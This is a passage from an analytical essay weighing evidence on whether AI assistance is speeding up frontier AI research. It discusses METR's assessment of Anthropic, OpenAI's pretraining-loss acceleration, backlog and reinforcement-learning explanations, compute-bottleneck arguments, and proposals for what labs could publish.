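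Google DeepMind's experience also suggests that faster coding doesn't guarantee faster progress. In *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

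In late November, however, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International). His remark and the October report could both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could contribute a great deal and still only keep the pace from falling. But the October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it rests on measurements.

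### Reinforcement learning, a year late

Anthropic's acceleration may have little to do with AI assistance. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) responds to METR's assessment by pointing to an earlier acceleration in the public Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Nearly all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old rate until late 2025, when that rate rose by a similar factor.

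Each company doubled its pace once, at a different time. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier might now be moving at four times its original pace. Nobody credited coding agents with the change in 2024, because they were too weak. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

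Epoch AI found that the 2024 acceleration coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning, models writing out their reasoning, and more compute spent on each answer. Three of its four measures accelerated. The fourth, which did not, used a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning had not targeted that setting, so this pattern is what one would expect if reinforcement learning drove the change.

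If the acceleration came from a late switch to large-scale reinforcement learning, progress should follow a steeper straight line, whereas help from AI systems that keep improving should bend the line upwards. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently doubled, which would favour METR's explanation, but a single straight line fits within the error bars. METR also had evidence that nostalgebraist couldn't see.

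If nostalgebraist is right, the acceleration is not evidence that researchers can skip validation. OpenAI had shown that large-scale reinforcement learning improves reasoning, so Anthropic was scaling up an idea that a competitor had already tested.

### Why OpenAI's loss started falling faster

OpenAI's data concern pretraining, where the case for large validation runs is strongest. Pachocki published the end-of-pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these losses and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's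 Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Steady growth in compute would have produced the opposite pattern. On the made-up curve from the first section, going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.07, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.05. Something else must have changed at OpenAI, unless its compute suddenly grew much faster or the measurements are misleading.

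Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The flat period may be partly an artefact, because the held-out sample is small and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and an uncorrected comparison would hide progress made before 2026. The later drop in loss would then look more exceptional than it was.

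gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the change without any help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research that had accumulated, and then used compute it had built up in the meantime for a few larger runs. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so these would fit into the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but thinks any more dramatic explanation should have to beat it.

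A backlog can produce a large apparent acceleration by itself. Suppose researchers make progress at a constant rate, but for two years none of it is used in a model. If models released over the next six months include all of that progress plus six months of new work, visible progress during those months is five times the underlying rate. The increase looks even larger when compared with the flat period before it.

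If gw is right, good ideas had to wait for a large run. For two years, what OpenAI's researchers learned from small models did little to lower the loss of its large ones, and extra researchers would mostly have added to the ideas waiting to be tested. Small experiments also apparently did not reveal the problem soon enough to prevent the failures, which counts in favour of large runs.

But when a large run finally succeeded, it tested two years of ideas together, and many of them worked. Researchers must have chosen most of these without a successful frontier run to check each one, which suggests that smaller experiments and judgment were a good guide. If so, a company needs an occasional successful large run, but not one for each idea.

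That argument is weakened because outsiders don't know how many of the waiting ideas failed and were dropped, and because OpenAI may have learned a good deal from its unsuccessful runs. OpenAI also had GPT-4.5, a larger model that did improve on the flat trend.

A backlog eventually runs out, so gw's explanation implies that the loss will soon fall more slowly unless larger runs sustain the pace. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to those advances. The next few models should help show who is right, if OpenAI publishes how much compute they took.

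### When loss and ability diverge

OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in early 2026, but Techkoll reports that two broad measures of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's index, did not speed up at the same time. Three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, and that improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes.

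According to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capabilities index. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, that 22-point gain is equivalent to a roughly thirtyfold increase in compute. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, and no scaling law fitted to pretraining losses would have predicted it.

Anthropic's pretraining loss, which Kaplan published in December, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of this difference to the earlier period, when Anthropic's loss kept falling and OpenAI's was fairly flat. This fits gw's explanation, because a company without a two-year blockage should have a smaller backlog to release. The two companies measured loss on different data, so the sizes of the declines aren't directly comparable.

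Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the capability growth in recent years.

Smaller final runs make validation easier. If outsiders believe a model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train when it took 5 × 10^25, they will think a 10^24 FLOP experiment is 1/500 the size of the final run, when it is 1/50. Anthropic may therefore be extrapolating from experiments closer in size to its final models than outsiders think, and it can run more tests near that size.

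Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can train a modest final model and still need a huge number of experiments to find the algorithms the model uses. So Kaplan's account is evidence that better algorithms can substitute for bigger final runs. It isn't evidence that judgment can substitute for experiments, because Anthropic may have tested every important change at close to full size.

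### How much of the bottleneck argument survives

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. After METR's assessment, Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger than expected and the third a bit stronger. Davidson has only slightly raised the estimate for the second stage, where a shortage of experiments would show up.

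Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. This is evidence against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that additional labour barely helps unless compute growth accelerates too. Davidson finds a moderate view more plausible, in which compute eventually caps progress at several times today's pace, and a doubling doesn't test it. Under the previous section's formula, ten times the labour speeds up algorithmic progress 3.2-fold with no cap and 2.4-fold with a cap of 5.7. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 is too uncertain to distinguish these cases.

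No one has yet observed this acceleration with compute held fixed, either. Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout, so the company kept getting whatever gains come from applying scale-dependent algorithms to larger runs. Those gains would stop if its stock of chips were fixed. Davidson counts METR's failure to find a bottleneck within the next twelve months as only slight evidence against this worry, given METR's uncertainty and the redactions. Davidson concludes that the evidence overall favours accelerating progress, but that it could still go either way.

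Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects a different kind of friction. Agents can already run experiments that lower a single number, such as test loss, but Lambert thinks that balancing many measures at once takes a different skill, and that the best researchers make many scalable ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage after pretraining, lies in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. Repetition and waste also increase as a company adds agents and compute. More automated researchers would then produce many more candidate improvements without making it much easier to find a combination that works in the final model.

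Agents scored poorly on pretraining in RSI Bench, which gives Lambert's argument some support, but the acceleration at Anthropic counts somewhat against a strong version of it. If METR is right about the cause of that acceleration, AI has already helped people improve whole models, whose scores depend on many abilities at once. But people were still combining the ideas, so the evidence doesn't show how well AI systems would combine them alone.

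*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The rough figures from Cunningham and colleagues, 9% against a required 15%, imply a shortfall of less than twofold. Naam argued partly from the absence of visible acceleration, but that was in September 2026, before METR's assessment, and this part of the case is now weaker. Naam's point that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources is harder to dismiss, because companies have been adding compute and people all along.

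### What the companies could publish

The most useful record for testing judgment across scales would list every idea that had passed small tests, with the gain the company expected from it in a large run and the gain it actually brought. The company would have to write down each forecast before the large run began, but it could leave out what the ideas were. With 40 ideas, an accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If accuracy rose from year to year while the small tests did not get bigger, researchers would be getting better at replacing large runs.

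Companies could also publish how many runs they make each year that use more than, say, a tenth of the compute of their largest final run. If progress doubled while that number stayed the same, each large run would be yielding more, but if the number doubled too, the acceleration would not be evidence that judgment and theory can substitute for large runs.

OpenAI could test gw's explanation by reporting when each major change in its recent models first worked in a small run and when it first went into a large one. Many gaps of two years would indicate a backlog. Short gaps, with most of the discoveries in 2026, would suggest that research itself had sped up.

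Published losses would be more informative if they came with the training compute of each model and a curve fitted to an older recipe. Readers could then convert a decline of 0.156 a year into a compute-equivalent gain.

Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might help competitors, but counts and forecast errors are less likely to help them than descriptions of methods. An outside evaluator with the access METR had could check the underlying records and publish only the totals.
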